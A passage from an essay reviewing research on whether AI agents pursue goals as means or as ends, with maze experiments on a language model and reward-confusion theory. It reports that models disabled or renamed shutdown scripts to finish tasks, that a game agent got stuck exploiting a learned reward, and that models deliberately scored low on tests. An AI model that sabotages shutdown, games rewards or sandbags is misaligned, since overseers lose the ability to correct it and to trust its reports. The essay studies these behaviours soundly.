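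Ward and colleagues deal with this by looking for the smallest *set* of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make some other action at least as good. Suppose getting outside and having a key on the hook are worth 5 points each, and fetching the key loses 1 point. Fetching it then yields 9 points. Leaving it on the table yields 5 if one of the two outcomes is guaranteed and 10 if both are. Both outcomes are therefore reasons for fetching the key, since leaving it is as good only when both are guaranteed. An empty table is not a reason, because guaranteeing the other two outcomes is enough without it.

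The same definition covers people who need several reasons before they act. In the paper's example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough. She also receives the charity's newsletter, which is a side effect.

With ten candidate ends there are 1,023 sets to try, so it is quicker to remove all ten at once and see whether the agent stops. If it does, the inspector can put them back one at a time, although for someone like Alice no single end would restart the behaviour.

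It is harder to test whether a stockpile is a means or an end. Suppose a robot collects every key it finds in case it meets a locked door. If an inspector opens one door, the robot will keep collecting, because it had no particular door in mind, so it may look as if it values keys for themselves. But if the inspector gives it a master key, a robot that collects keys as a precaution should stop. Nobody can believably offer an AI system everything that money might buy, so with money the inspector has to rely more on whether the system ever spends it.

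Then there are habits that have outlived their purpose. Policy B fetches the key even when the door is open, so it fails the removal test, but that doesn't mean it wants the key for its own sake. *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a second test that helps here. Cut off everything that a thing leads to, then change how the agent can get it, and see whether the agent adapts. An agent that values the thing in itself will find the new way. For the locked room, the two tests give:

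| Robot | The door is already open | Keys no longer open anything, and the key is in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| wants the key in order to leave | ignores the key | leaves the drawer shut |
| wants the key for itself | fetches the key | opens the drawer and takes it |
| runs policy B | fetches the key | leaves the drawer shut |

### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues ran a version of the removal test on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model is given a whole maze as text and told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, moving one square at a time. In some mazes, a locked door blocks the way, and the model has to step on a key before it can pass. In others, the researchers removed the door but left the key. A third kind has two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and each of these mazes is paired with an otherwise identical one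 without the key. The researchers did about 100 runs of each kind.

| | Key and door | Key, no door | Two paths, one with a key | Two paths, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

When the door was gone, the model left the key alone in 83% of runs, so it mostly behaved as if the key were a means. In the other 17% it picked up a key that couldn't help it. The model made few non-optimal moves in these mazes. Of those, 75% went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance.

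The two-path mazes are weaker evidence. Taking the key adds no steps there, so a careful agent might pick that path in case it had overlooked a door. In a maze with no door and no second path, a detour to the key adds steps.

One explanation for the useless pickups is that the model kept a subgoal after it no longer served a purpose. But the model can't have kept it the way a BDI agent keeps an intention, because the prompt for each move contains the rules, the current maze and whether the model has the key, but no record of earlier moves or plans. Any leftover subgoal would have to be a habit that training put in the weights.

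Arghal and colleagues suggest that keys often go with progress in games in the model's training text, and that this association may compete with the task in the prompt. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, allows for such cases. He distinguishes means that an imposed end makes necessary from behaviour that merely looks instrumental and arises when training, inputs and surroundings happen to combine in a certain way.

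The prompt may also explain this behavior. It describes keys and doors at length and stresses that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. In a maze without a door, a model could take this as a hint to pick up the key. Two changes would help to separate this explanation from the key's association with games. Calling the key "item Q" would weaken the association but leave the hint in place, and cutting the passage about doors would remove the hint.

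The model may instead have been wrong about the maze. Arghal and colleagues' probes give this idea some support, although the probes were trained only on mazes without keys or doors. A nonlinear probe identified what was on each square with about 70% accuracy. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the probe's imperfect map. The model's moves agreed with these 82.5% of the time, and on average 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. Many of the model's mistakes therefore look like those of an agent heading for the goal with a poor picture of the walls. Such an agent might well fetch a key for a door that isn't there. Researchers could check this by training a probe to detect doors and testing whether it finds one in the model's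 map of a maze that has none.

The activations also contained traces of a plan. Another decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once. Using activations recorded just after the model finished reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the first five moves together better from activations recorded before the reasoning, but still got all five right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

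These probe readings don't show what controls the model's moves. The researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers together always did. And because the probing didn't cover keys, it can't show whether the model represents a key as something it needs for a door.

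### Does a means come with limits?

The removal test shows when an agent gives up a means, but not how carefully it behaves while pursuing one. Some alignment researchers argue that a means carries limits that an end lacks. If a cook wants nothing in the world except one chocolate cake, the oven can melt as soon as the cake is done. But if the same cook goes out for cocoa powder, breaking the eggs on the way would defeat the purpose. The errand has an unstated condition, which is not to make the rest of the recipe harder. (A planner that protects its causal links is following a condition of this sort.)

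They then consider a cook whose goal is the success of a restaurant, who doesn't know what the next customers will order and shares the kitchen with others. This cook should save ingredients, clean up and put the eggs where colleagues will look for them. Almost every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money, so keeping these available helps with nearly any order. They suggest that an AI system could perhaps do without a final goal. If all its goals were instrumental, it would avoid spoiling the things that most goals, including people's, depend on. It would therefore tend to stay out of people's way and let them see what it was doing.

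One critic objects that the restaurant example depends on the cooks sharing an end. Agents who know that they share an end have good reason to coordinate and be open with each other, whether or not their current goals are means. An agent that cared only about generally useful things might fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, and it is unclear why it would respect anyone with different ends. The proponents reply that it would build such things only in ways that left them available for other people's plans. After this exchange, the critic saw more merit in the idea, but still expects fixed limits to be either too easy to get around or so strict that they paralyse the agent, so an agent that isn't sure whether it is about to do damage needs someone to ask.

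Another critic points out that a head chef may close the restaurant for renovation to serve the end all the cooks share, even though this ruins the other cooks' plans for the month.

Classical planning supports the first part of the argument but not the extension. A robot whose plan no longer needs the key can drop it down a drain, and has no reason to save it for the next robot. To make the robot more considerate, someone would have to give it further goals or make it expect goals it doesn't know yet.

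The first part is still useful to an inspector, because carelessness can show what a means is not for. If the key hangs from the lock on a chain, and the robot smashes the lock to get the key, then it isn't getting the key to open that lock.

### When a means hardens into an end

Another alignment researcher doubts that the line between means and ends is sharp. On this view, people start with a few early values and develop strategies for serving them, which become entrenched and give rise to strategies of their own. The researcher compares this to the genes for chlorophyll, which evolved early and are now hard to replace because so many later genes depend on them. One could predict a good deal about how a plant evolves by assuming that all its other genes exist to pass these on, even though chlorophyll genes aren't special in that way. Goals might likewise differ only in how much else depends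 on them and how hard they are to replace.

People who want to keep the distinction reply that a means depends on a belief, such as the chocolate-buyer's belief that the supermarket sells chocolate, while liking chocolate doesn't. A means also doesn't always harden into an end, since many people do a job for years without coming to love it. An intermediate position compares subgoals to a firm's employees. The firm usually lets people go when they stop being useful, but some become hard to fire and eventually change what the firm does.

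If strategies do harden gradually, the inspector should measure how far the robot will go for the key after the door has opened. A yes-or-no result from the removal test would miss the most important information, which is whether the robot takes one extra step or fifty. Repeating the test over many runs would also help, since a habit that fades once it stops being useful is less worrying than one that persists.

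### Paying for the means

Training can turn a means into an end more directly, by rewarding it. It doesn't take much, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show with an example that has only three states. To fit it to the locked room, imagine a robot porter that opens doors for people:

- *Waiting.* This earns nothing. If the robot tries to get the key, it succeeds on one step in 15.
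- *Holding the key.* This costs 1 point per step. The robot can stay like this or move on to the door.
- *Opening the door.* This earns 20 points, and the robot then goes back to waiting.

A robot that always moves on takes 17 steps per round on average: 15 waiting, one holding the key and one opening the door. It earns 19 points per round, or 1.12 per step. The worst a robot can do is get the key and then stand still forever, which earns −1 per step.

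The *reward* $r$ of a state is what the state is worth in itself. Its *value* $V$ also counts what it leads to. Holding the key has a negative reward but a high value, because it comes just before 20 points. Marklund and colleagues ask what happens if the reward function used in training mixes the two:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V,$$

where $\beta$ is the degree of confusion between means and ends. Working this out for the porter, with values measured relative to waiting, gives:

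| | Waiting | Holding the key | Opening the door | Average per step if it opens doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 |
| Value | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 | – |
| Mixed, β = 0.10 | 0 | 0.8 | 19.9 | 1.22 |
| Mixed, β = 0.15 | 0 | 1.7 | 19.8 | 1.26 |

With $\beta = 0.10$, opening doors yields a reward of 1.22 per step and holding the key yields 0.8, so the robot keeps opening doors. With $\beta = 0.15$, holding the key yields 1.7 per step, and the best policy is to hold it forever. This is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward, even though the mixed function still gives nearly twelve times as much reward for opening a door as for holding a key.

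Marklund and colleagues derive conditions that put the tipping point at a $\beta$ of about 0.126. The tipping point falls to 0.002 if an open door is worth 1,000 points and the robot gets the key only once in 1,000 steps. They prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst behaviour if the final goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

A system that learns its reward function from people's choices can easily mistake a means for an end. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she prefers the taste will cook her more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream. Offering her one would be a removal test. A common method of reward learning asks people to compare short clips of behaviour and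 assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also judge what is likely to follow, and each clip shows a single step, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1 in the porter example.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. An agent that learned its reward from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for one minute is a step towards recovery, but a cured patient stops coming, so a therapist rewarded for such steps might ask for one-minute exercises forever.

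The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect real reward functions to mix reward and value in messier ways than their formula allows. They say a task is vulnerable when the agent can't reach the final goal often and can stay indefinitely in a state that is useful but unrewarding.

### Self-preservation or unfinished work?

In most worries about AI systems resisting shutdown, staying on is a means, since a system that has been switched off can't achieve much. Marklund and colleagues describe how it could also become an end. If a person wants the system to shut down, and the reward function rewards steps toward shutdown, the system may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. When a system resists shutdown, the removal test can help show whether staying on is a means or an end.

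In 2025, Palisade Research reported that several language models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model asks for one problem at a time and has to submit its answers at the end. With the third problem comes a warning that asking for another will shut it down. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to ask. They ran each version 1,000 times:

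| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. When Gemini didn't comply, it tried to submit its answers early, save its work, or rename or disable the shutdown script. In the second version, it always explained in its written reasoning that it had to finish the task or at least not lose its progress.

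The last version is a removal test. Once the problems are done, staying on no longer helps the model finish them, and the resistance disappears. The third and fourth versions are less informative about motives, because they leave the model's reason for staying on in place and only add a stronger reason to stop. A model with a mild wish to survive could also have obeyed in those versions. Google DeepMind accepts that there may be such a preference but thinks the setup is too sensitive to wording to reveal it. A more direct test for one would be to wait until the model has finished, say nothing about priorities, and then announce that a newer model will replace it.

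Gemini may also not have believed that the shutdown was real. The possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle came up in 33% of its non-compliant runs in the first version and 89% of those in the second.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, also attributes the behaviour to the unfinished task. It covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, and finds that clearer instructions don't always work equally well. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message.

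The two groups largely agree that staying on was a means, but they and others dispute how reassuring this is. Google DeepMind regard the behaviour as a sign that unclear instructions could cause accidents, rather than that the model has its own agenda. A commenter on their post replied that resistance as a means was the worry all along. A model that works out that it can't finish its task if switched off can work out the same about many other tasks, and nobody can write an exception into the prompt for every harmful means. Another commenter replied that this was narrow reasoning about one task, and saw no evidence here of a general tendency to stay on. The difference matters most for tasks without an end. A model that resists until it has finished ten maths problems will soon stop resisting, but one whose task is to keep a website running never finishes, so the last version of the test could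 never begin.

It can also be hard to know what a test has removed. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, March 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learns that if it scores above 50% on an arithmetic test, its developers won't deploy it and will make it unlearn what it knows. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could have answered nearly everything correctly. The prompt also said that the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often took this to mean that they wanted a low score, so what looks like self-preservation may have been an attempt to do what they wanted. Two separate rewrites meant to clarify the request cut R1's rate of low scores to 6.5% and 4.2%. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero.

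Gerson and Aditya conclude that the models had misunderstood what the user wanted. That is probably right, but the rewrites did more than clarify the request. One put a note above the consequences telling models to ignore them, and the other moved them to a list of changes at the bottom of a longer file. A model that cared about being deployed might have scored well only because it had overlooked or dismissed the threat. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a companion piece, calls such changes to the prompt or the environment by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about motives, but gives the same warning about them. Researchers could check by counting only the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions the threat and takes it seriously. If R1 still answers the arithmetic correctly in those runs, it wasn't holding back to save itself.
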